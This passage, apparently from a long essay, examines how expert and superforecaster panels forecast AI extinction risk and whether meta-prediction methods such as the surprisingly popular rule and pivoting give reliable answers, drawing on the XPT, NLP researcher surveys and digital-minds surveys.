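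Some people are also more used to very small numbers than others. The superforecasters' median for AI extinction by 2030 was one in a million. A participant who writes "1%" whenever she means "almost certainly not" would give high forecasts on every subject and predict that others would too. This might explain why participants who worried more about AI also worried more about asteroids, even if they were not generally pessimistic. In a survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were about six orders of magnitude lower when the institute asked for odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute expected the effect to be smaller among the tournament's participants, who had more practice or more settled views. Karger told Rodriguez that researchers do not yet know how to get reliable forecasts of such unlikely events.

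If comfort with small numbers is the explanation, intersubjective accuracy measures a real skill, but one that is more useful for telling 0.0001% from 0.01% than for deciding whether the risk from AI is closer to 0.4% or 20%.

The scale also affects how short-range and long-range forecasts compare. The gap between the two groups' medians for AI extinction grows from 0.02 percentage points for 2030 to 2.6 for 2100, while the ratio of the medians falls from 200 to 8. Karger and colleagues' finding is about the strongest proponents, not these medians, but whether a forecast is "extreme" can also depend on the choice of scale.

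### Who knew the panel better?

Superforecasters had higher intersubjective accuracy than experts. Hadshar reports that this advantage came entirely from predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts.

Better general judgment should have helped the superforecasters on both tasks. Hadshar suggests a simpler reason for the difference, that superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. They may have known from experience that their colleagues rarely give high probabilities to dramatic events. Half of the scored predictions were about this community, which gave its members an advantage.

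This could also affect the comparison within each group. An AI expert who had taken part in earlier forecasting tournaments would have known more about how superforecasters think, and might also have picked up their scepticism. If so, she would have had both a high score and a low forecast. A superforecaster new to the community would have been at a disadvantage whatever he thought about AI.

The most worried participants may have had the opposite problem. Someone who knows mainly people from effective altruism could overestimate how worried the panel was because the colleagues she had met were unrepresentative of it. Her error about the panel would then be weak evidence about her reasoning on AI. But this explanation overlaps with a search for confirming evidence, because people choose their company partly for its opinions.

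These explanations can be tested, because the Forecasting Research Institute has published the tournament's anonymised data and code. An analyst could score the predictions in ratios as well as in percentage points and see whether the best predictors still gave lower estimates. Scoring only the predictions about experts would remove the advantage superforecasters had from knowing one another. The analyst could also check whether the least worried participants underestimated others' forecasts by as large a factor as the most worried overestimated them. If they did, both camps were projecting their own views onto others, and it would be a mistake to single out the most worried.

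### The first forecasts come due

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared participants' accuracy on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known outcomes by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant. Well-educated members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

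The two groups made different mistakes. Both underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. The table gives the average probability that each group assigned to what happened, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The first three rows cover standard tests for language models.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
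| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The same wave of progress in language models produced all four outcomes, so they are far from independent. If they were independent, we could multiply the ratios between the two columns and conclude that the experts' forecasts fitted the results 65 times better. If they count as a single piece of evidence, the ratio is only about 2.5.

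An earlier experiment by Jacob Steinhardt gave a similar result. Sarma and colleagues report that both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH between 2021 and 2023. By the second year the AI experts' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. The experts expected faster technological change in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but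 less accurate on climate. Equal accuracy overall therefore doesn't mean that the two groups were equally good at forecasting AI.

Forecasters' short-run accuracy had no clear relation to their beliefs about long-run risk, which is the most important result for the dispute about extinction. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This is slightly surprising, because the resolved questions favoured people who expect little to change. A simple rule that predicted no change beat the individual forecasters, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. If scepticism about AI catastrophe were part of a generally sound habit of expecting continuity, the sceptics should have had an advantage on such questions.

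A reader of the institute's 2023 announcement had already noticed that some forecasters with excellent results elsewhere, including the group Samotsvety, gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. He acknowledged that the sample was small and that he might have been looking for this pattern because his own estimate was high.

The near-zero correlation between short-run accuracy and risk estimates limits what we can infer from intersubjective accuracy. We can divide skill at predicting others into a part that varies with short-run accuracy and a part that is unrelated to it. If the correlation is exactly zero, the first part is also uncorrelated with risk estimates, so the link between predicting others well and giving low estimates must come entirely from the second part.

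That second part might still be valuable. It could be an ability to judge arguments about the distant future, which 38 short-range questions would not test. But it could equally be familiarity with superforecasters or an effect of the scale. The 38 questions also measure accuracy only roughly, so a modest correlation between accuracy and risk estimates could have gone unnoticed.

A more direct check would test whether the people who best predicted others' views in 2022 were also the most accurate on the 38 questions. The institute's summary of the results does not report this comparison. Studies of other tournaments have found that the two skills are correlated, as Hadshar also notes, but those studies used questions on which crowds are usually fairly accurate.

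The next group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would be nine times as likely under the experts' forecast as under the superforecasters', but a no would be only 1.09 times as likely under the superforecasters' forecast, so a no would provide almost no evidence about which group to trust.

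## What do AI researchers believe about one another, and are they right?

XPT participants predicted other people's forecasts of extinction. A few other surveys have asked people in AI to predict their colleagues' opinions, mostly on other subjects. Specialists often misjudged one another, but on the questions closest to AI risk, the average guess in the largest of these surveys was almost exactly right. The surprisingly popular rule depends on differences between predicted and actual opinions, so it is of very little use on those questions.

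### A field's picture of itself

In May and June 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language, for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022). They took the idea from a survey of philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, who suspected that a field's received wisdom depends less on what its members believe than on what they think their colleagues believe.

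Respondents read 32 statements and said whether they agreed, weakly agreed, weakly disagreed or disagreed. There was no neutral answer, but they could say that a question made no sense or that they knew too little. They then predicted what percentage of active NLP researchers would agree at least weakly, choosing from five ranges (0–20%, 20–40% and so on). The average prediction counts each range as its midpoint. Of the 480 people who finished the survey, 327 had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. The analysis covers only these 327, about 5% of everyone who met this condition.

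Individual predictions were poor. A typical researcher did slightly worse than someone who knew nothing about the field and always chose the middle range, around 50%, which would have given an average error of about 17 percentage points. Respondents who were "completely confident" in their predictions had the largest average error of any group, at 20.9 points, while those who were only "slightly confident" had the smallest, at 18.5 points. The group's average predictions were off by about 12 points, because averaging cancelled out some of the individual errors.

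The average predictions also stayed close to the middle, ranging from 35% to 73%, while actual agreement ranged from 17% to 89%. Michael and colleagues suggest that some respondents may have guessed near 50% when they were unsure. As in the trivia study, predictions this close to 50% leave few chances for the surprisingly popular rule to overrule the majority.

### What the rule picks

The table applies the rule to eight of the statements, using figures from the version that Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2023) published a year later.

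| Statement (shortened) | Predicted agreement | Actual agreement | Surprisingly popular answer | Date by which it can be checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will solve practically any important problem in NLP | 47% | 17% | disagree | 2100 |
| Recent work on large models is a significant step towards artificial general intelligence | 57% | 57% | neither | none |
| NLP funding and jobs will fall by at least half within 10 years | 38% | 30% | disagree | 2032 |
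| NLP funding and jobs will fall by at least half within 30 years | 51% | 62% | agree | 2052 |
| The most-cited papers of the next 10 years will more likely come from industry than academia | 64% | 86% | agree | 2032 |
| At least one of the five most-cited systems in 2030 will draw on linguistics or cognitive science | 42% | 61% | agree | 2030 |
| Governments should regulate NLP systems | 35% | 41% | agree | none |
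| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war | 37% | 36% | disagree | 2100 |

The rule and the majority pick the same answer on 26 of the 32 statements. On one other, the actual and predicted shares are equal, and on two the respondents split evenly, so there is no majority. The rule picks the minority view on only three: that most research on text generation is on the wrong track, that most research on interpreting opaque models is too, and that governments should regulate NLP. All three are largely matters of judgment. The gap on regulation shows that more researchers favour it than their colleagues realise, but it doesn't show that they are right.

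None of the dated statements has reached its deadline. The first to do so will be the statement about the most-cited systems of 2030, on which the rule strongly favours "agree". Michael and colleagues found that result surprising, because even the most-cited systems of 2022 seemed to draw little on recent linguistics or cognitive science.

The statement about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a person's, comes closest to having a known answer. The large models of 2022 led to the systems whose results in mathematics and other tests surprised forecasters in the XPT. Most people would now call the work of that time a significant step, so the 57% who agreed look right. But respondents also predicted, on average, that 57% would agree, so the rule picks neither side.

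### The unpopular view that everyone thought was popular

The survey's largest gap between predicted and actual agreement was about scaling, the practice of improving AI by using more computing power and data. Respondents predicted that 47% would agree that scaling could solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17% did. The rule rejects this view because agreement was 30 points lower than predicted.

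Under the theorem behind the rule, a gap like this comes from evidence about the question itself. Here there are at least three other explanations:

- Enthusiasts for scaling may have been unusually visible. About three quarters of the respondents followed the field on Twitter, and Michael and colleagues think public discussion may have given a false impression of how common the view was.
- Respondents were predicting the opinion of the whole field, but the researchers compared their predictions with the opinions of those who took part. Of these, 73% were academics, while scaling is mainly associated with industry.
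- A respondent with no idea how popular the view was could have chosen the middle range.

The sample's mix of academics and people in industry clearly matters on a related question. When asked whether private firms have too much influence on NLP, 82% of academics agreed, compared with 58% of people in industry. The average prediction was 61%, which would have been about right for a survey of industry researchers. On other questions, the mix can't fully explain why predictions were wrong. Respondents predicted that 53% would want more use of ideas from other sciences, but even among those in industry, 68% did.

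Researchers could expect a great deal from scaling and still reject a claim about practically every important problem, so the 30-point gap doesn't show that scaling was nearly exhausted. Progress since 2022 has been faster than either experts or superforecasters in the XPT expected, which fits the minority's optimism. But it doesn't prove the statement, which was about "established existing techniques". By 2023, as Michael and colleagues noted, the leading models were already using new training methods as well as more data.

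In the two-world example, an informed minority lost because its campaign led people to overestimate its size. If scaling enthusiasts knew something their colleagues had missed, the same thing happened to them.

### An accurate guess about catastrophe

Respondents predicted that 37% would think an AI catastrophe as bad as nuclear war was plausible, and 36% did. The rule picks "disagree", but a one-point gap means almost nothing. With about 300 answers, chance alone could easily move the actual share by five points, and a handful of people changing their minds would reverse the result. The researchers also counted predictions of "20–40%" as 30%. If people who chose that range typically had 27% in mind, that could be enough to close the gap.

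Researchers' predictions about artificial general intelligence are only weak evidence that they understood how their field was divided. On average, they predicted that 56% would agree it should be a priority for NLP researchers, and 58% did. Michael and colleagues therefore call it a "known controversy", but the average would also have been close to 56% if many people had no idea and guessed about 50%. The prediction about catastrophe is better evidence of knowledge, because guessing 50% would have been wrong by 14 points.

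An accurate average can still hide a lot of projection. Suppose the 36% who thought a catastrophe was plausible predicted that 55% would agree, and the other 64% predicted 27%. The average prediction would be 37%, as it was in the survey, even though the first camp guessed 19 points too high and the second 9 points too low. The average would also be 37% if everyone had predicted 37%. We would need each camp's average prediction to tell these cases apart, but the published average combines them.

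The wording causes another problem. One respondent might call a 1% chance "plausible", while another might reserve the word for 20%. Some respondents said that "all-out nuclear war" was too strong and that they would have agreed with a milder statement. Others objected to the idea that AI systems make decisions at all, because people design, train and deploy them. The rule assumes that people vote differently because they have seen different evidence, but some respondents may have agreed about the evidence and interpreted the question differently.

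Some groups were much more worried than others. 46% of women agreed, as did 53% of people who considered themselves part of an underrepresented minority in NLP. Michael and colleagues suggest that these answers may reflect the disproportionate harm that technology already does to these groups. If so, they may have had relevant experience that most of their colleagues lacked, or a different kind of catastrophe in mind. We can't tell which from the votes or the average prediction.

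### Conscious computers by 2040

In a more recent survey, *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 people for probabilities about "digital minds", which they defined as computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median participant, surveyed in February and March 2025, gave a 40% chance that a system able to benefit or suffer at least roughly as much as a typical human would exist by 2040.

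Each participant also predicted the median answer of others in the same field of expertise, and those who predicted well earned more money. The table shows the results, followed by the minimal pivot, 2*x* − *z*, which moves a group's forecast (*x*) away from its meta-prediction (*z*). This correction is only an illustration; Caviola and Saad did not make it.

| Group | People | Median forecast (*x*) | Average prediction of that median (*z*) | Minimal pivot | Minimal pivot on the log-odds scale |
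|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research and policy experts | 18 | 50% | 32% | 68% | 68% |
| Digital-minds researchers | 18 | 50.5% | 42% | 59% | 59% |
| Philosophers and scientists | 20 | 35% | 33.2% | 36.8% | 36.8% |
| Professional forecasters | 7 | 15% | 30.4% | −0.4% | 7% |
| No specific expertise | 4 | 31.5% | 32% | 31% | 31% |

The AI experts and the professional forecasters started 35 points apart. The pivoting correction widened the gap to 68 points, or 61 on the log-odds scale.

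Four of the five groups predicted a median between 30% and 33%, but their actual medians ranged from 15% to 50%. Perhaps most participants didn't know what their colleagues thought and guessed similar, moderate figures. If so, the correction moves each group's median about twice as far from 32%, regardless of what its members know about digital minds.

In the model behind pivoting, that common figure would reflect evidence that everyone shares, and each group would have moved away from it because of private evidence. But the AI experts and the forecasters would then have evidence about the same future, and it should be combined. The chance can't be 68% for one group and zero for the other. If we treat all 67 participants as one panel and weight each group by its size, the average of the group medians is 41%, the average prediction is 35% and the corrected forecast is 47%. This forecast is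 rough because nobody was asked to predict the whole panel's answer, but it shows that the result depends heavily on how we divide participants into groups.

Caviola and Saad offer several explanations for why participants in the more confident groups underestimated their colleagues' confidence. They may have thought they had special insight, which is the case pivoting is designed for. They may have thought other people were generally too cautious. Or experts may keep quiet about expecting digital minds soon for fear of seeming unprofessional, which would create pluralistic ignorance.

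The last explanation is that the survey attracted people who expect digital minds soon, and that participants did not allow for this. Most participants reported some connection to communities that take the possibility seriously, such as effective altruism. If the AI experts who took part were unusual in this way, 32% might be a good estimate of what AI experts in general believe. Moving the forecast from 50% to 68% would then exaggerate the sample's bias.

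The numbers are also fragile. The formula should use the same kind of average for both inputs, but here *x* is a median and *z* is the mean of people's predictions of that median. With seven forecasters, the median is one person's answer, and one forecaster predicting 90% instead of 20% would raise the mean prediction by ten percentage points. Of the gaps they tested, Caviola and Saad found only the AI experts' statistically significant, and they considered the forecaster group too small to test.

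Many participants said their forecasts allowed for the chance that a catastrophe would prevent anyone from creating digital minds. Someone very worried about extinction might therefore have given a lower probability, so we also can't treat these forecasts as a measure of worry about AI.

The same correction doesn't always widen the gap between groups' estimates. Participants also estimated what share of citizens would believe in digital minds ten years after the first one was created, and again predicted their own group's median answer.

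| Group | Median estimate | Average prediction of that median | Minimal pivot |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research and policy experts | 57.5% | 53.9% | 61.1% |
| Digital-minds researchers | 55% | 46.6% | 63.4% |
| Philosophers and scientists | 66% | 61.7% | 70.3% |
| Professional forecasters | 64% | 57.5% | 70.5% |

Here all four groups underestimated their own median, so the correction moves them all upwards and slightly closer together. None of these gaps was statistically significant.

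### Did better predictors hold different views?

Caviola and Saad also checked whether participants who predicted their own group well had different opinions about digital minds. They combined each person's accuracy on the two questions into one score and compared it with about 50 other answers.

Accuracy mostly made no difference. The correlation between accuracy and the probability of digital minds by 2040 was 0.10, well within what chance would produce. Four of the 50 correlations were statistically significant by the usual standard, but we would expect two or three by chance, and none passed the stricter test that accounts for the number of comparisons.

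Three of the four concerned how fast the population of digital minds would grow. Participants estimated how long after the first digital mind the total welfare capacity of all digital minds would match that of a given number of humans. Better predictors expected this to happen sooner. For a billion humans, the median among the top quarter of predictors was two years, compared with five for the whole sample. For a trillion, it was nine years, compared with ten.

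Caviola and Saad think this may be a real relationship, because the correlation had the same sign for all four population sizes they asked about and grew stronger as the sizes increased. But the four answers are not independent. Someone who expects digital minds to match a billion humans quickly will probably expect them to match a trillion quickly too, so a chance correlation with one answer would tend to appear in the others.

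If the relationship is real, people who predicted others well expected more dramatic change here, whereas in the XPT they gave lower estimates of existential risk. Caviola and Saad also warn that someone might predict colleagues' answers well because she could guess who had been invited. Her success would then be little evidence of good judgment about digital minds. One explanation for the XPT result is similar, that superforecasters predicted other superforecasters well because they knew them.

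### AI safety researchers and effective altruists

In 2024 the company AE Studio ran two similar surveys. One was for AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, and the other was for effective altruists who don't work in that field. Respondents rated statements on a five-point scale and then predicted how their own community would rate them.

*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports that roughly 125 alignment researchers were good at predicting which lines of research their colleagues found promising. They were less accurate at predicting their colleagues' views on a more divisive question, whether work on making AI safer is incompatible with work on making it more capable. Most thought the two were compatible but expected their community to disagree. They also overestimated how highly their community valued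 intelligence compared with skills such as working with others.

*Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports results from about 250 effective altruists that are more relevant to AI risk. Respondents rated work on AI and other existential risks at 3.84 out of 5 on average, but they expected the community to rate it 4.43 on average. Most still found work on AI risk somewhat promising. The minimal pivot would lower the rating from 3.84 to 3.25.

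Whether that would be an improvement depends on why the prediction was too high. Discussing the results, the researchers noted that the predictions matched a 2020 survey of effective altruists better than the new answers did. Perhaps opinion had changed since 2020 and members hadn't noticed. But AE Studio had recruited almost all the respondents through posts on two online forums, so they may not have been typical. If the predictions were right about the community and the sample was unrepresentative, the correction would move the rating in the wrong direction.

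People can also underestimate how worried others are. One reader who commented on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a report on an earlier survey, had predicted the answers in advance and reported that the real estimates of risk were substantially higher. The reader had also compared the results with about 15 published estimates and was surprised that they were near the top. This is only one person's experience, but it shows that someone who knows the published estimates well can still fail to predict what a particular group will say.

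### A prediction due in 2030

The largest recent set of meta-predictions about AI comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere who make monthly forecasts. One question, which caused confusion about probabilities, asked what share of the panel would say at the end of 2030 that "rapid" best described AI progress up to then. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the average expert predicted 23%.

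The blogger titotal points out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that this 23% is a predicted share of the panel's future vote, not the probability of rapid progress. We also can't apply the surprisingly popular rule to this question, because the rule compares what people believe now with what they predict others believe now, and the panel will vote after seeing what happened. Predicting that vote therefore mostly means predicting AI progress and how experts will describe it. To use the rule, the institute would also have to ask each panellist which scenario she now expects and what share of the panel she thinks would give the same answer.

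When the panel votes, the institute will learn which experts best predicted their colleagues' verdict. It can then check whether those experts were also more accurate about measurable events, such as test scores and sales of AI products. Few surveys of AI experts allow this comparison, because most ask for predictions of others' opinions only on matters that nobody can check for decades.

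## Do the assumptions of these methods hold for AI catastrophe?

Existing surveys of AI experts were not designed for these methods, and a purpose-built panel could ask better questions. But the methods work only under conditions that hold fairly well for questions about state capitals. Each of those conditions is in doubt when the question is whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100.

### Different evidence or different starting points?

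The methods treat a gap between experts' own forecasts and their predictions of others' forecasts as a sign of private evidence. This makes sense if the experts share a common prior, because then they can disagree only if they have seen different evidence.

*Rationality Requires Common Priors*, a post on Robin Hanson's blog, describes the usual model of a rational agent, in which every change of belief comes from a change in information. If the same holds for differences between people, a "worldview" consists of evidence gathered in the past. A superforecaster who distrusts long chains of argument may have watched many of them fail. An AI researcher who expects fast change may have seen systems quickly pass tests that were expected to take years. Neither could convey that experience in eight weeks of discussion, but it would still be private evidence that meta-predictions might help to weigh.

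*Peer Expectation in Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Kong, 2024) gives a simple example of how this could work. One weather forecaster puts the chance of rain at 70% and another at 30%. One of them knows everything the other knows and more, but we don't know which. If each expects the other to say 30%, the one who said 70% must be better informed. She can work out her colleague's forecast because she has all of his information. He lacks some of hers, so he can only expect her forecast to match his on average.

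The two AI camps don't fit this pattern. If experts in either camp had thought the other camp knew everything they knew and more, they would have adopted its forecast once they heard it. In the adversarial collaboration, the camps heard each other out, and the concerned experts still finished at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%.

Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people share a prior, reason by Bayes' rule and have common knowledge of each other's probabilities (each knows the other's figure, knows that the other knows hers, and so on), their probabilities must be equal. So unless the disagreeing camps were far from common knowledge, they had different priors or at least one of them reasoned badly.

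Philosophers call a similar problem *peer disagreement*. On the "equal weight" view, someone who disagrees with an equally well-informed and capable person should give that person's opinion as much weight as her own. Thomas Kelly and other critics reply that she need not move so far if she has judged the evidence correctly. Adam Elga defends equal weight but limits it in a way that suits the AI dispute. Two people who disagree about abortion, for example, usually disagree about many related questions too, so each has grounds to doubt the other's judgment on the whole subject, and neither regards the other as a peer.

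The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* lists four related questions on which the AI camps also disagree: how soon AI will far surpass people, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. The two camps would also change their minds in response to mostly different events. Concerned participants cared most about progress in making AI systems do what people intend, while sceptics cared most about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power.

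If the camps differed only in their starting probabilities, shared evidence would not change the ratio between their odds. Evidence that multiplies the odds by ten would move the median sceptic from 0.12% to 1.2% and the median concerned participant from 20% to 71%. The concerned participant's odds would still be about 200 times the sceptic's.

The camps may also reason from different models, with one treating AI as another technology that spreads slowly and the other as the arrival of a more intelligent species. In *The Wisdom of a Confused Crowd*, Mailath and Samuelson (2018) study a prediction market in which every trader uses Bayes' rule but applies it to a different model of the world. They point out that the market's outcome then no longer obviously conveys information. Sarma and colleagues suggest that forecasting of advanced AI may be at an even earlier stage, where people lack shared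 standards for what counts as evidence.

If the panel's members differ only in outlook, a surprisingly popular answer gives no information about AI. It shows only that the members misjudged how common each outlook is, as in the earlier example of pluralistic ignorance.

Experience that people can't put into words may explain some of the gap between the camps. But the camps spent eight weeks sharing everything they could, so differences in how they weigh evidence seem a better explanation for most of it.

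A common prior matters so much because, in Kong's analysis, meta-predictions help by revealing it. In the Philadelphia example, the prior is 50%, and people forecast either 60% or 20% depending on their evidence. If we ask what they expect a colleague to forecast, the answers are 51.2% and 46.4%. If we then ask how they expect a colleague to answer that question, the answers are 50.1% and 49.6%. Each further question brings the answers closer to 50%. The answers of two camps with different priors would not, in general, approach the same number, so an organiser could in principle test for a common prior this way, although people would soon lose track of the questions.

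Even with a common prior, a single round of meta-predictions leaves some error. For two forecasters with independent evidence, Kong finds that the lowest achievable worst-case error falls from at least 15 percentage points without meta-predictions to about four or five with them. That is a large improvement for a forecast of rain, but the remaining error is still larger than the gap between the XPT superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%.

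### Can today's evidence settle the question?

The theorem also assumes that the group's combined evidence identifies the right answer. In the model, each additional respondent brings another independent clue, so a large enough panel can become practically certain. No number of experts could be certain today about 2100, because the outcome depends on decisions people have not made and systems nobody has built.

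If the two-world example were applied directly, one world would be heading for catastrophe and the other would not. Experts in 2026 might see almost the same evidence in both. If 42% would vote yes in the first world and 40% in the second, the surprise could never exceed two points, while chance alone can easily move the vote of a panel of 100 by five points.

The best reply is to ask about the present instead, as Prelec and colleagues suggest. Experts could vote on whether current evidence supports a risk above 1%. That question already has an answer if there is a fact about what the evidence supports. People who share standards of evidence can reasonably assume there is, but the opposing camps on AI risk may not share those standards.

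*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from the research centre CSET, argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mainly from ignorance, not randomness, and describes how people with the same evidence can therefore give different numbers. In its example, one side of a die is known to have a star and three others might have one. Someone who counts only the known star puts the chance of rolling a star at 1/6, while someone who counts every side that could have one says 4/6. CSET recommends other mathematical tools that keep these two figures separate, using terms such as "belief" and "plausibility".

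An expert who counts only demonstrated dangers and one who counts every danger that nobody has ruled out could arrive at 0.1% and 20% from the same evidence. Pivoting would treat their disagreement as a difference in private evidence. Asking experts for both the risk that evidence has established and the risk that it hasn't excluded would at least show how much of the disagreement arises this way.

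### How many independent opinions does a panel contain?

Experts on AI risk learn from one another. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasting communities and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same errors. Organisers can add to the problem through the material they give forecasters. One reader of the XPT report counted seven earlier estimates in the background material on AI risk, four of them exactly 5%.

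The table shows how much this matters in the two-world example, where the rule picks "yes" if more than 75% vote yes. It assumes that 50 people are split evenly among schools of thought, that everyone in a school relies on the same piece of evidence, and that people still predict the vote as if each person had separate evidence.

| Separate pieces of evidence behind 50 votes | Chance of a wrong verdict if "no" is true | Chance of a wrong verdict if "yes" is true |
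|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 17% | 7% |
| 2 | 36% | 19% |
| 1 | 60% | 10% |

A panel of 50 people from two schools of thought is far less reliable than a panel of 50 independent people, and recruiting more members of the same schools would not improve it.

Some evidence suggests that the AI camps are more varied than this. The Forecasting Research Institute found that people within each camp disagreed about which dangers were most likely and how likely they were. Two concerned experts who expect different kinds of disaster are not simply repeating each other, but they may still share a premise, such as that AI will far surpass people within decades. If that premise is wrong, both forecasts are probably too high.

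Organisers could ask each member which arguments and sources affected her forecast most. If 40 of 50 members named the same three essays, organisers should not count their forecasts as 40 independent pieces of evidence.

### Where should a panel draw the line?

A vote on AI catastrophe needs a cutoff well below 50%, because otherwise nearly everyone would vote no. Chen and colleagues rule out such unanimity in a version of their method that uses votes. They make a "no herding" assumption, which requires that each person's estimate have some chance of being above 50% and some chance of being below it.

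Prelec and colleagues' proof holds for any cutoff, so if people vote yes whenever they put the chance of catastrophe above 1%, the surprisingly popular answer indicates whether the catastrophe will happen, not whether its probability is above 1%. A large panel that met all the assumptions would therefore get the same answer with cutoffs of 0.1%, 1% and 10%, as long as each cutoff left some members on both sides. If the answer changes with the cutoff, some assumption has failed or the panel is too small.

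Suppose a panel produced these results:

| Cutoff | Members above it | Average prediction | Surprisingly popular answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 70% | 80% | no |
| 1% | 40% | 35% | yes |
| 10% | 20% | 25% | no |

No one's average error is more than a few points, except at the lowest cutoff, where it is ten. Yet an organiser who asked only about the 1% cutoff would report the opposite verdict from one who asked only about the 10% cutoff. The verdicts also can't all be true as statements about the size of the risk, because a risk above 1% can't also be below 0.1%.

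The main advantage of voting is that people find it easy. Chen and colleagues tested an alternative that keeps more detail. They asked 199 people at the National University of Singapore about the prices of NFTs, digital artworks whose ownership is recorded on a blockchain. Each participant saw 10 of 20 works, divided 100% among four price ranges, and then predicted how others would divide theirs on average.

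Their method, which fits a line to the forecasts and meta-predictions, missed by an average of 1.25 ranges, compared with 1.5 for choosing the range with the highest average probability. When the researchers combined the four ranges into "low" and "high", their method was right on 12 works and the surprisingly popular rule on ten. Always answering "low" would have been right on 11. The method also placed all four of the most expensive works in lower ranges, which is discouraging for its use on extreme events.

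Date ranges would suit AI risk better than a single cutoff date. A panel could divide its probability among a catastrophe before 2050, one between 2050 and 2100, a later one, and none. The camps in the adversarial collaboration gave fairly similar chances of very bad outcomes over a thousand years but spread them differently over time. A yes-or-no question about 2100 does not reveal this pattern.

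### Who is on the panel?

Suppose 80% of concerned members and 20% of sceptical members put the risk above 1%, and everyone predicts that half of the panel will do so. On a panel of 100 with 70 concerned members, 62 people vote yes, and "yes" is surprisingly popular. On a panel of 100 with 30 concerned members, 38 vote yes, and "no" is surprisingly popular. The members of each camp have the same evidence and make the same predictions in both cases, so the verdict changes only because the organisers invited a different mix of the two camps.

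Real panels could easily differ by this much. The adversarial collaboration recruited its concerned experts through a funder's staff and the effective altruism movement. In the XPT, experts were several times as likely as superforecasters to have attended an effective altruism meetup.

A panel's vote can also shift if one side drops out more than the other. In the XPT, 51% of experts and 19% of superforecasters dropped out. If a panel began with 100 members on each side, and the concerned left at the experts' rate and the sceptics at the superforecasters' rate, 49 concerned and 81 sceptical members would remain, and the yes vote would fall from 50% to 43%. The Forecasting Research Institute noticed that the sceptics in its adversarial collaboration spent more time on each question and were more likely to meet deadlines, so a panel that demands a lot of work may keep more of its sceptics.

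In principle, members could account for how their panel was recruited when predicting the others' answers. If everyone on the first panel knew that 70 members were concerned, they would predict 62%, and neither answer would be surprisingly popular. The verdict in the example therefore depends on members not knowing who was invited.

Drawing members at random from a defined group, such as authors at leading AI conferences, would prevent the organisers from picking their friends. But some of those invited would decline, and the organisers would still have to choose which group to draw from. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI researchers know the subject but have no special skill in forecasting, that superforecasters have the opposite strengths, and that we have no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give each.

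### Will people answer honestly?

Members of an anonymous research panel have little reason to lie. The two camps may also be closer on policy than their forecasts suggest, which would give them even less reason to do so. Many sceptics in the adversarial collaboration found their own forecasts worryingly high. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of a disaster that killed most people.

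The methods also have an advantage when experts hold confidential information. An employee who has seen an unpublished test result may not be allowed to describe it, but she can still give a higher forecast and predict that others will give lower ones.

If a government promises to act on the verdict, panel members gain a reason to misreport their predictions. On the panel with 30 concerned members, "no" wins because 38% vote yes and everyone predicts 50%. If 25 of the concerned members predicted 0% instead, the average prediction would fall to 37.5% and "yes" would win. They could do this without misstating their own views about AI. Using the median prediction, as Schoenebeck and Tao do, would prevent this manipulation.

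Chen and colleagues propose paying for honesty without waiting for the outcome. Organisers would pay some members for predicting the group's average accurately, and the rest according to how well their own forecasts matched the answer the method selects. If the method always finds the truth, honest forecasts earn the most. But the payments reward honesty only for experts who trust the method. An expert who believes the risk is 20%, but is sure that this panel will produce the answer "no", would earn more by reporting 0%.

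If the organisers publish the results and then repeat the survey, members will remember the last vote and predict something close to it. Any gap between the predicted and actual votes in the second round will then mainly reflect what has changed since the first. That could warn of new private evidence, but it would no longer help with the original disagreement.

The panel's verdict could also affect the risk. Sarma and colleagues describe how forecasts of advanced AI can change what they predict by attracting money and talent or prompting regulation. An expert who expects the panel's warning to succeed might honestly give a lower forecast than one who expects politicians to ignore it. Asking experts to estimate the risk if policy stayed the same would remove that difference.

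### Checks a panel could run

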